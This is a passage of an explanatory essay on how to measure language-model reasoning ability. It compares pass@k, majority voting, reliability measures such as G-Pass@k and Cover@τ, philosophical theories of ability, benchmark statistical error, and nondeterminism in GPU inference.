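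They tested it with 500 samples per problem from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from 2025. On MATH-500, the vote got 86.4% right, the reward model alone 83.6%, and the combined method between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold. The best threshold got only five more problems right than the vote alone, and the thresholds were compared on the same 500 problems. A more relevant result for the dispute is that the model's ten most frequent answers included the right one on 90.0% of problems, only 3.6 points above the vote's score. A right answer could still lie outside the top ten, so the full gap may be larger. Even so, the 57-point gap for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a poor guide to newer models on similar problems.

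The size of the gap can also depend on training. With many samples, the vote scores 70 points higher than a single sample on problem B and 5 points lower on problem A. Voting raises a benchmark score only to the extent that such gains outweigh the losses.

Haffoudhi and colleagues compared two ways of training models to match names to knowledge-base entries. After RLVR, pass@k rose as they drew more samples, but the most frequent answer was no more accurate than a single sample. After distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, the accuracy of the most frequent answer stayed close to pass@k. At the largest size, their main comparison is between a Qwen model trained with RLVR and a Gemma model trained by distillation, so the difference may not come from the training method alone.

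### Checkers that make mistakes

Defenders of pass@k can reply that some fields have a checker that can select a correct answer from the samples. This is a good reply for formal proofs, because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. Unit tests are less reliable. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines the effect of sampling programs until one passes an incomplete set of tests.

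Suppose that a sample is correct with probability p, and that it is wrong but passes the tests anyway with probability q. If every correct program passes, the first program to pass is correct with probability

p / (p + q)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so drawing more samples makes the search more likely to end but doesn't make the accepted program more likely to be correct. With p = 5% and q = 1%, the accepted program is correct 83% of the time. With p = 0.5% and the same q, this falls to 33%. In both cases, the chance that some program passes approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

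Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide whether a program was really correct. One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. One program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers but still passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers.

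Weaker models produced more of these false positives. For some of these models, even unlimited sampling with the original tests could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o sample. A nearly correct program can pass an incomplete set of unit tests without any luck, so Yue and colleagues' argument that a program is very unlikely to pass by luck applies only when the set is full.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted, even with no penalty for making attempts. On any one problem, another attempt is worthwhile only if p is more than four times q, and p and q stay the same from one attempt to the next. The best number of attempts is limited because the model solves the easy problems within a few attempts,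 so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

These numbers depend on the tests and on the assumed penalty. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. For some models, the false positive rate rose slowly enough that many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. The experiments covered only programming tasks with human-written tests, but the formula applies more widely, including when one language model judges another's answers.

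Checkers also reject some correct solutions. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the benchmark lists as correct, and at least one solution failed for 35 of 122 problems. These errors make pass@k too low. They do less harm than false positives to someone searching for a solution, because a later correct sample may still pass.

### When the common answer is wrong and a rare one is right

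One objection to judging a model by majority vote is that hard problems are often hard because the tempting answer is wrong. Suppose we ask a model whether 8,051 is prime. In most samples its answer is yes, but in a few it gives the factorization 83 × 97. By majority vote, the model can't solve the problem, even though those few samples contain a complete solution that anyone can check with one multiplication.

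Defenders of this view reply that solving a problem includes knowing when one has solved it. A student who hands in twenty different answers, one of them right, has not shown that they can do the exercise. If a model produces the factors of 8,051 in a few of its samples but can't distinguish them from its wrong answers, it lacks part of the ability, and whoever picks out the right sample supplies that part.

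This reply is convincing only if the model can't tell which of its answers is right. The vote gives no evidence of that, because it counts answers without having the model compare them. A model that calls 8,051 prime in most samples may still be able to multiply 83 by 97. An experimenter could show the model both answers with their reasoning and ask which is right. If it reliably chose 83 × 97, it would have everything it needed to solve the problem, and the vote would have failed only because counting was the wrong way to combine its samples.

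Early evidence suggested that models' own probabilities were a poor guide to which answers were correct. "Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability that PaLM-540B gave to the response. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, against 74.4% for the unweighted vote. The adjusted probabilities were nearly the same for all responses, and the paper concluded that the model could not distinguish well between correct and wrong solutions. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with Codex-S, choosing by average log-probability did beat a single sample, but by far less than choosing by the unit tests. Both experiments used models from 2021 and 2022 and measured the models' judgement only through token probabilities. A current model that checks each solution in writing could do much better.

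How good such a check has to be depends on how rare the right answer is. Suppose that the model reviews each of its own samples and keeps those it judges correct. Let α be the share of right answers it keeps, and β the share of samples with the leading wrong answer that it keeps. After the review, the right answer beats that wrong one in the vote if

c·α > w·β

On problem A, with c = 5% and w = 40%, α has to be more than eight times β. A model that keeps 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones would just meet this condition. If the right answer appeared in only 0.1% of samples, α would have to be more than 400 times β, so a model that kept 90% of its right answers could keep at most about 0.2% of the samples with the leading wrong answer. A self-check can therefore make a moderately rare right answer the most frequent one much more easily than it can a one-in-a-thousand success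 of the kind pass@1024 counts.

Repeating the check helps only if its mistakes vary. A model that treats 8,051 as prime because it has no small factors may approve the same faulty argument every time. Using other models as judges doesn't fully solve this. Bay and Yearick cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which nine different judge models made such similar errors that together they were worth only about two independent votes.

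When a self-check works, supporters of the vote can accept the result and keep their view. Checking the samples before counting adds a step, but the model still does it without being told the solution, and the most frequent answer after checking can be right even when the plain vote is wrong. A check within a single chain of thought may also change the answer before the count. Whether the model "can solve" problem A then depends on how much work it is allowed to do before the count. Pass@k relies on an outside judge for the correct samples that the model's own checks still can't pick out.

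## The view that an ability must be reliable

In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye "once in a lifetime" and cannot do it again. Kenny concluded that the player lacks the ability to hit the bullseye. J. L. Austin had earlier described the reverse case, in which he misses a very short putt and insists that he could have holed it. These examples are reasons not to infer an ability from one success or deny it after one failure.

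Someone who accepts both verdicts can't judge a language model by one greedy run or by whether any of 1,000 samples is correct. They will say that the model can solve a problem only if it succeeds often enough, so they need to know its success rate. By most such standards, a model can't solve problem B, because 70% of its samples are wrong, even though a vote over many samples picks the right answer.

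### Lucky hits and missed putts

Kenny argued against the principle that anyone who does a thing must have been able to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) sets out his argument along with a related example about cards. Kenny can pick a card that is either red or black from a pack on request, but he lacks the ability to pick a red one on request, even though he will often happen to do so.

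Pass@k with a large k relies on the principle that Kenny rejects, since it counts a problem as solved if one sample is correct. Defenders of pass@k could reply with a distinction, which the encyclopedia credits to Alfred Mele, between simple ability and a stronger kind that requires control. A person who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to do so, but no control over the result. Pass@k could then be a measure of simple ability. But simple ability is easy to have, since anyone with a die has the simple ability to roll a six.

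Kenny's examples only partly fit a model with a 5% success rate. Drawing a card blindly gives a red one half the time, and careless throwing occasionally hits a bullseye, so neither success needs any skill. But when the answer to a problem is a large, unusual integer, blind guessing practically never works, so a 5% success rate needs another explanation. The darts player also can't repeat his success, whereas a model with a 5% success rate will produce about 50 correct answers in every 1,000 samples. The examples therefore give good reason to discount successes that luck would explain, but much weaker reason to demand that a model succeed most of the time.

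Austin was arguing against a different view, the theory that being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. He tried to hole the putt and missed, so the theory implies that he was unable to hole it. Its defenders can answer by distinguishing general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court has a general ability to serve, but not the specific ability to serve there and then. Similarly, Austin might have had a general ability to hole short putts without being able to hole that one. Austin ruled out this reading, saying that he meant "conditions as they precisely were". Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, lists philosophers on both sides.

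An experimenter can rerun a language model under almost the same conditions, which nobody can do with a missed putt. The model, the question and the settings stay the same, and only the random draws differ. If the model solves a problem in 90 of 100 samples, one of the 10 failures is very weak evidence that it can't solve the problem, and it makes sense to say that it could have succeeded on that attempt. We can't say the same of a failure under greedy decoding, which in principle gives the same response every time.

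### Ability as a rate of success

In *Agents’ Abilities*, Jaster (2020) develops the idea into a general theory. On her account, a person has the ability to do something if and only if they do it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. The darts player almost never hits the bullseye when he intends to, so he lacks the ability. Austin holes the putt in most of the relevant situations, so he has the ability to hole it even though he missed.

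The theory also makes ability a matter of degree. A forecaster who is right nine times out of ten is better at predicting the weather than one who is right half the time. Jaster calls this dimension reliability and separates it from achievement, the quality of each performance, which matters more for a pianist than for an archer. When a grader marks answers only as right or wrong, ability can vary only in reliability, and the success probability p is its natural measure.

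Jaster's definition needs some adjustment before it applies to a language model, because it refers to intentions, and whether a model has any is disputed. The obvious substitute is the set of runs in which the model receives the problem. Jaster extends the theory to abilities such as digestion, which people exercise without intending to, so the general idea doesn't require intention.

Dropping the condition that the agent tries may even help. Storrs-Fox objects that a theory that measures reliability by success among attempts ignores failures that happen before a person tries. He imagines Emma, who always succeeds in taking a sweet from a bowl when she tries, but occasionally gets distracted before she can try. Her ability is slightly unreliable, yet her success rate among attempts is 100%. The usual measures for language models avoid this problem because they count every run, including those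 in which the model goes off topic and never gives an answer.

A drawback of requiring reliability is that failures caused by the experimenter's limits also count against the model. In *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) allowed ordinary open models 8,192 tokens per response but, to save money, gave ordinary commercial models only 4,096. A response that hits the limit before reaching an answer counts as a failure, even if the model would have answered correctly with a higher limit.

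The "relevant possible situations" are harder to carry over. Jaster uses the philosopher Ruth Millikan's example of a driver who improves by learning to drive safely on ice as well as dry roads. Sampling one prompt repeatedly is like testing the driver on the same stretch of road. It shows how often the model solves one problem in one wording, and a model that had merely memorized the answer could score 100%. Testing the ability more broadly would require rewording the problem or changing its numbers.

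### How many of the samples must be correct

Pass^k, the measure from *τ-bench*, requires all k samples to be correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its score on that problem is p^k, which falls quickly as k grows unless p is close to 1. To have an even chance of getting every sample right, a model needs a success probability of 84% with 4 samples, 95.8% with 16 and 99.3% with 100. With unlimited samples, any chance of failure brings the score to zero. Storrs-Fox remarks that people rarely, if ever, have infallible abilities, so by that standard they can do almost nothing. With unlimited samples, pass@k is too lenient, because it approaches 1 on any problem the model has some chance of solving.

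At small k, comparing the two measures can show whether a model's failures are spread over all tasks or confined to some of them. In the 2026 *DMAIC-Bench* results, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 26 of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts and 15 of them all three times. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, solving 26 at least once would imply a success rate of 23% per attempt, and it would have solved only about 1% of the tasks all three times. Its successes were therefore concentrated on tasks that it solved fairly reliably, although three attempts are too few to distinguish a 75% success rate from a 100% one on any single task.

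Liu and colleagues proposed a less severe measure, G-Pass@k, which requires only a chosen share τ of the k samples to be correct. (The letter has no connection with the name of *τ-bench*.) For one problem with success probability p,

G-Pass@k at threshold τ = Σⱼ C(k, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(k−j)

where j runs from τk, rounded up, to k. Each term is the chance of exactly j correct samples. A threshold just above 0 requires one correct sample and gives pass@k, while a threshold of 1 gives pass^k. With p = 80% and k = 16, the chance that all 16 samples are correct is 2.8%, but the chance that at least 12 are correct is 79.8%.

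In practice, an experimenter has n samples, of which c are correct, and replaces each term with C(c, j) · C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k samples that contain exactly j correct samples. Liu and colleagues found that the estimates fluctuated when n was small, and they recommend making n at least three times k.

They drew 48 samples per question at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.8. The table gives their results for three models on the 15 questions in Part 1 of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. All three models date from 2024, so the scores are now only of historical interest.

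| Standard | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 20.0% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| At least 1 of 16 samples correct | 33.3% | 30.1% | 60.5% |
| At least 4 of 16 | 28.1% | 15.7% | 43.5% |
| At least 8 of 16 | 11.5% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| At least 12 of 16 | 0.2% | 13.3% | 32.4% |
| All 16 | 0.0% | 13.3% | 15.6% |

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got three of the 15 questions right with greedy decoding. Its sampled scores are about what a model would get if it solved three questions in slightly under half of its samples, two more in about a quarter, and the rest never. It could not be trusted to get any question right. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct did worse by greedy decoding and by pass@16, but its score stays at 13.3% from 8 samples up to all 16, which means it solved two questions nearly every time. It therefore looks more able than the 32B model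 on this exam if an ability must be reliable.

With only 15 questions, each one is worth 6.7 percentage points, but a similar reversal appeared on a larger set. Liu and colleagues assembled LiveMathBench from 119 recent exam and competition questions, each in English and Chinese. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 69.6% of them at least once in 16 samples, compared with 47.3% for Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411. When all 16 samples had to be correct, the Mistral model led by 32.9% to 29.0%.

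Pass@16 can also hide how hard a set of questions is. QwQ-32B-Preview had a pass@16 of 92.3% on questions from mock Chinese college entrance exams and 88.4% on questions from the Putnam competition, a very difficult contest for university students, so the two sets look almost equally easy if one success in 16 samples is enough. But the model got all 16 samples right on 55.0% of the entrance-exam questions and only 11.7% of the Putnam questions. The Putnam set has just 11 different questions, but a gap of more than 40 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

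Accuracy often drops by more than half from greedy decoding to the all-16 score, which requires all 16 samples to be correct. Liu and colleagues describe these drops as evidence that the models' reasoning is unstable. Part of each drop comes from the choice of k, the number of samples that must all be correct. A model with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly on any one sample would score 44% when k is 16, and few people would call it unstable.

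Grading errors also have a large effect here, because wrongly rejecting one correct answer makes the whole group count as a failure. Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare each answer with the key. In a check on 300 answers from each of five models, it agreed with GPT-4o between 94.0% and 98.7% of the time. If a grader rejected 2% of correct answers at random, a perfect model would score only 72% when all 16 answers must be marked correct.

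Another of their experiments bears on the worry about memorized answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 200,000 math examples and then, in other versions, added between 6 and 16 rounds of test questions to the training data. Greedy accuracy rose with the number of rounds, but the gap between greedy accuracy and the all-16 score was between 18 and 26 points in the versions trained on test questions, compared with 5 points in the version that was not. Some widening is expected, because the all-16 score cannot be far below a greedy score that is already low. Even so, partial memorization produced right answers that the model could not repeat consistently, and a reliability measure detected some of what greedy accuracy missed. It would not detect an answer that the model had memorized perfectly.

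### Cover@τ and its relation to pass@k

G-Pass@k still depends on k. With k = 16 and a threshold of 75%, a problem that the model solves 80% of the time scores 0.798, because sometimes fewer than 12 of the 16 samples are correct. *Beyond Pass@k* removes this dependence by applying the threshold to the success probability p itself. Cover@τ is the share of problems for which p is at least τ, so with the same threshold the problem in the example counts as solved. As k grows, G-Pass@k approaches Cover@τ, except on problems where p is exactly τ.

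Plotting Cover@τ for every threshold from 0 to 1 gives a curve that never rises. At low thresholds, it shows how many problems the model solves at least occasionally, and at high thresholds, how many it solves dependably. Majority voting is equivalent to Cover@0.5, as *Beyond Pass@k* treats it, only if the right answer needs more than half of the votes. When a plurality is enough, the two measures can give very different results, as they did in Bay and Yearick's MATH-500 samples.

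The paper's main mathematical result is that pass@k is a weighted average of this curve:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

The proof starts with a single problem, for which pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This function is zero at p = 0 and its derivative is k(1 − p)^(k−1), so it equals the integral of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) from τ = 0 to τ = p. The integral can extend to τ = 1 without changing its value if the integrand is multiplied by an indicator that equals 1 when p ≥ τ and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all the problems leaves the weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) unchanged and turns the indicator into the share of problems with p ≥ τ, which is Cover@τ.

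The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) add up to 1, and k determines how they are spread across the thresholds. With k = 1, they are the same at every threshold, so pass@1 is the unweighted area under the curve. With k = 16, thresholds below 10% receive 81.5% of the weight, and thresholds above 50% receive about 0.0015%. With k = 1,024, half of the weight lies below a threshold of 0.068%. Pass@1024 is therefore almost the same for a problem that the model solves 5% of the time as for one that it always solves.

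The same argument works for pass^k, because p^k is the integral of kτ^(k−1) from 0 to p:

pass^k = ∫₀¹ kτ^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

The weights for pass^k are the mirror image of those for pass@k. With k = 16, thresholds above 90% receive 81.5% of the weight in pass^k. The two measures therefore summarize the same curve, but pass@k emphasizes low thresholds and pass^k emphasizes high ones.

*Beyond Pass@k* also proves that if one model's curve is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high for every k. The reverse doesn't hold. In the paper's example, model A solves every problem with probability 0.5, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others.

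| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@4 | 93.75% | 50% |
| pass^4 | 6.25% | 50% |
| Cover@0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| Cover@0.8 | 0% | 50% |

Pass@k puts A ahead for every k above 1, but those scores don't show that only B solves any problem reliably. The Cover@τ curves cross at a threshold of 0.5, with A ahead by 50 points below it and B ahead by 50 points above it. The areas under the two curves are therefore equal, as they must be for two models with the same pass@1.

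Real models can differ in a similar, less extreme way. *Beyond Pass@k* reports tests of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after several kinds of RLVR, including GRPO and KL-Cov, a method designed to stop a model's responses from becoming too uniform. On a set of integration problems, pass@1 was nearly the same for GRPO (59.7%) and KL-Cov (58.6%), but GRPO led by 66.0% to 62.0% at a threshold of 0.2, and KL-Cov led by 56.3% to 48.7% at 0.8.

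The low end of the curve has the same weakness as pass@k. One of the paper's test sets has only 30 different answers, so a model can exceed a very low threshold just by guessing.

### Where to put the threshold

Any particular value of τ looks arbitrary. With a threshold of 80%, a model gains an ability when its success rate rises from 79% to 81%, even though nothing important seems to have changed. High thresholds also clash with how people talk about difficult skills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives hitting a Major League fastball as an example of a rare and notable ability, yet even the best hitters in baseball get a hit in fewer than four of every ten official at-bats.

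Comparing Kenny's cards with the hitters shows that no single threshold can be right for everything. A star hitter plainly has the ability to get hits, despite succeeding less often than someone who tries to draw a red card, which works half the time without any such ability. The cases differ in how often an unskilled person would succeed. Half of all blind draws are red, but an untrained person would almost never get a hit off a professional pitcher. A sensible threshold therefore has to be well above the success rate of guessing, which is 25% on a multiple-choice question with four options and close to zero on a problem whose answer is a large integer. This sets a minimum for τ on each kind of problem but leaves open how far above it τ should be.

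Jaster answers that context decides, as it does with "tall". A boy can be tall for his kindergarten class but not tall enough to reach the window sill, and these statements don't conflict because they use different standards. She applies this to a poor driver who can get a car from one place to another without running anyone over. If someone asks whether this person can drive, the true answer is yes when a car needs moving across an empty parking lot, but no when it has to cross a crowded city.

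One doubt about theories of this kind, recorded in the encyclopedia, is that a person's abilities shouldn't depend on what interests other people. The comparison with height mostly answers this doubt. The boy's height is the same in both conversations, and only the height the speaker requires before calling him tall varies. Likewise, a model's success rate on a problem doesn't depend on who is asking. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, similarly reports how long a task models can complete at a 50% success rate and, separately, at 80%.

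Supporters of pass@k can't fairly object to arbitrary thresholds, because they use one too. Choosing k = 1,024 effectively sets a threshold of roughly 0.07%, though the cutoff is gradual rather than sharp. With Cover@τ, the threshold is at least explicit, and it doesn't drop when cheaper sampling lets people choose a larger k.

If context decides the threshold, however, two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether training gave a model a new ability. Suppose again that RLVR raises a model's success probability on problem A from 5% to 80%. The model could already solve the problem before training if the threshold is 1%, but not if it is 50%.

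People who hold this view could avoid arguing over which threshold to use by publishing the whole Cover@τ curve and letting readers choose their own. The curve contains only the success rates of the individual problems, sorted by size, so the threshold would play no part in the measurement and would only determine when to say that a model "can" solve a problem.

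## The view that there is only a success rate, measured with error

The imaginary model gives the right answer to problem A in 5% of samples. Some would say that this success rate is all there is to know about the model and the problem under the settings used, and that asking whether the model can "really" solve it adds nothing.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, come close to this view by treating evaluation as a statistical problem. To check their method, they replaced each model with 30 biased coins, one per question. Each coin has a fixed chance of landing heads, and each toss is evidence about that chance, but nobody would say that a coin that landed tails had an ability the toss failed to show.

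If a model has only a success rate on a problem, a wrong greedy answer followed by a few correct samples needs no special explanation. The greedy run produced one response, which is weak evidence about how often the model succeeds.

On this view, much apparent hidden ability would be noise. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 problems, and someone tests it once with each of ten prompts that don't affect that chance. A typical run scores 50%, but the best of the ten scores 64% on average. The tester could easily conclude that the highest-scoring prompt had brought out a hidden ability that the other nine did not.

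### The error on a 30-problem contest

Researchers often test models on the 30 AIME problems from a single year. Each problem is worth 3.3 points. If a model's expected accuracy is μ and it answers M problems once each, the standard error (the typical size of the error in its score) is

√(μ(1 − μ)/M)

At 50% accuracy on 30 problems, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. A 95% confidence interval around a score of 50% runs from about 32% to 68%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 2,500 problems.

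This error has two causes. The model may have drawn better or worse responses than usual, and the contest may have contained easier or harder problems than usual. To separate them, we can treat the problems as a random selection from a large pool in which the success probability p has mean μ and variance v. With n samples of each of M problems, the variance of the average score is

v/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(nM)

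where E[p(1 − p)] is the average of p(1 − p) over the pool. The term v/M is the between-problem part, and the term with n in it is the within-problem part. Drawing more samples per problem reduces only the within-problem part, while adding problems reduces both. When n is 1, the sum is μ(1 − μ)/M, the square of the standard error above.

### How much scores change from run to run

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the within-problem part of the error. They ran nine small models 20 times each on three math benchmarks and changed only the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. Independent draws on 30 problems have a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points, so the 15 points probably describe the gap between high and low runs.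 In their main results, which average ten runs per model on AIME, the largest standard deviation on the 2024 problems is 8.9 points. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, most standard deviations are below 2 points.

One of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. At that accuracy, the formula gives a total standard error of 8.3 points for one run. Variances add, so the choice of problems accounts for about 6.7 points (4.8² + 6.7² ≈ 8.3²). With those two numbers, we can estimate the error of other test designs:

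| Test of a model like this one | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 30 problems, 1 sample each | 8.3 points |
| 30 problems, 10 samples each | 6.9 points |
| 30 problems, unlimited samples | 6.7 points |
| 300 problems, 1 sample each | 2.6 points |

Taking ten samples on each of 30 problems reduces the error only a little, while taking one sample on each of 300 different problems reduces it by more than two thirds.

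The between-problem part of the error matters only to someone interested in contest problems in general. For only the 30 problems on the 2024 exam, the standard error is 4.8 points after one run and 1.5 after ten. The between-problem part also matters less when comparing two similar models on the same problems, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small.

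They used repeated runs to recheck several models that other groups had trained further from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy and the standard deviation across single runs. The standard error of a ten-run average is about a third of that deviation.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 22.3% ± 5.2 |
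| Open-RS2 | 31.3% ± 7.7 | 22.7% ± 5.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% ± 5.5 | 24.0% ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 30.3% ± 4.3 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks. A single lucky run could make Open-RS2 look 10 points better than the model it came from. DeepScaleR's gain of about 8 points appears on both exams and is too large to be seed noise.

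STILL-3 is a harder case. Hochlehnert and colleagues count it among the models with no significant improvement, but it gained 6.0 points on AIME 2024, where the standard error of the difference between two ten-run averages is 2.3 points. On AIME 2025, it gained 1.7 points with a standard error of 2.6. The model may have improved slightly, or its training may have suited the 2024 problems in particular. More runs on the same 60 problems would not be enough to determine which explanation is right.

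### Prompts and graders

Averaging over seeds doesn't remove errors that affect every run in the same way. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models with a math-specific prompt inside the model's chat template (the standard markers around a user's message), with the template alone, and with neither. Models trained to follow instructions did best with both, and their accuracy dropped without the template. A researcher who left it out could run the test 100 times and get a very precise estimate that was still too low.

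Evaluation software can have a similar effect, because programs differ in how they phrase the prompt and how they find the final answer in a response. S1.1-7B scored 22.2% on AIME 2024 in one program and 17.7% in another, with the same hardware, decoding settings and seeds. Each score averages three runs, so the scores correspond to 20 and 16 correct responses out of 90, a difference that could be due to chance. A second model scored 26.6% in both programs.

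Answer checking can produce much larger errors. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, mention a coding test on which GPT-4 seemed to get worse after an update. The format of the model's code had changed superficially, and the test rejected the new format. The drop in the measured success rate was therefore no evidence that the model had become worse at programming.

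### Different text at temperature zero

Greedy decoding gives the same response every time in principle, but often not in practice, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the result depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

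Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of addition changes between identical requests. Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many parallel cores, and a server usually handles several users' requests together in a batch. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial results. The rounding therefore depends on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server.

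Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. The result changed when the batch size changed. The lab therefore disputes the explanation many engineers had given for varying outputs, which is that parallel cores finish their work in an unpredictable order.

The company then sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

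In that example the first difference was harmless, but on a math problem it can change the answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran greedy decoding on all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They repeated the test in three number formats. BF16, a common choice for running language models, stores 7 bits of a number's digits, FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23. The table gives the standard deviation of greedy accuracy across the 12 combinations, in percentage points.

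| Model and benchmark | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The DeepSeek model writes long chains of thought, so rounding errors have many chances to change the text. They do so only when two tokens are nearly tied, but Yuan and colleagues found that near-ties are common in reasoning models. In one case, "know" was more probable than "have" on one setup (49.8% to 43.9%), while "have" was more probable on another (46.65% to 46.64%). On MATH-500, over 90% of the DeepSeek model's responses diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

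These results are good evidence that one greedy run should not be given special status. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same DeepSeek model on AIME 2024 with random sampling, and its score had a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs. The comparison with 9.15 for greedy decoding in BF16 is rough because the settings differed, but greedy decoding apparently varied at least as much as random sampling.

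When the decoder samples at random, rounding stops a fixed seed from reproducing a result, because once a single token changes, the rest of the response is effectively a new draw. Yuan and colleagues argue that rounding also adds error, but there is little sign that it makes the average less accurate. With 16 samples per AIME problem, the DeepSeek model's average accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six setups. Sampling alone would produce about 1.6, since the standard deviation between single runs was 6.3 points. In FP32, the measured standard deviation of the average was still 1.2 points.

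A similar caution applies to a hardware test by Hochlehnert and colleagues, who ran the same models on five computer clusters. Accuracy on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. If each score was an average of ten runs, seed noise alone would spread the five scores over 4 to 5 points.

Researchers can make greedy decoding repeatable, but doing so takes more memory or time. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues also offer a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which needs 34% less memory than full FP32. With Thinking Machines Lab's method, a test job took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that this method makes results repeatable on one type of GPU but not across types, and proposes a way to get identical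 results on different types.

A repeatable score can still be inaccurate, because it rests on one response per problem. Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with several runs and error bars when resources allow, and FP32 for a single greedy run.

### Estimating the rate with Bayes' theorem

If a model fails all eight attempts at a problem, its observed success rate is zero, but few people would bet that it will never succeed. Hariri and colleagues deal with this by starting from a prior, a description of which success rates are plausible before any testing. Their default is a uniform prior, under which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After c correct samples out of N, Bayes' theorem gives an updated distribution for p, called the posterior, with mean

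m = (c + 1)/(N + 2)

and variance m(1 − m)/(N + 3). After eight failures, the mean is 1/10, and p has a 95% chance of being below 28%. A range like this is a credible interval: given the prior and the data, it contains p with the stated probability. Unlike some common approximations, it doesn't shrink to zero width when every sample fails or every sample succeeds.

For a whole benchmark, the Bayesian method averages the posterior means over the problems. With N samples per problem and a plain average accuracy of a, the result is (Na + 1)/(N + 2). This rises with a, so when all the models have the same number of samples, the method ranks them exactly as pass@1 does. It adds an estimate of uncertainty, and it extends to graders with more than two categories, such as those that separate out partly correct answers or refusals.

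Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner while two models' credible intervals overlap. This rule is stricter than it may sound. If two models' posteriors have the same standard deviation and the means are 2.5 standard deviations apart, the ranking has a 96% chance of being right by Hariri and colleagues' formula, yet the two 95% intervals still overlap.

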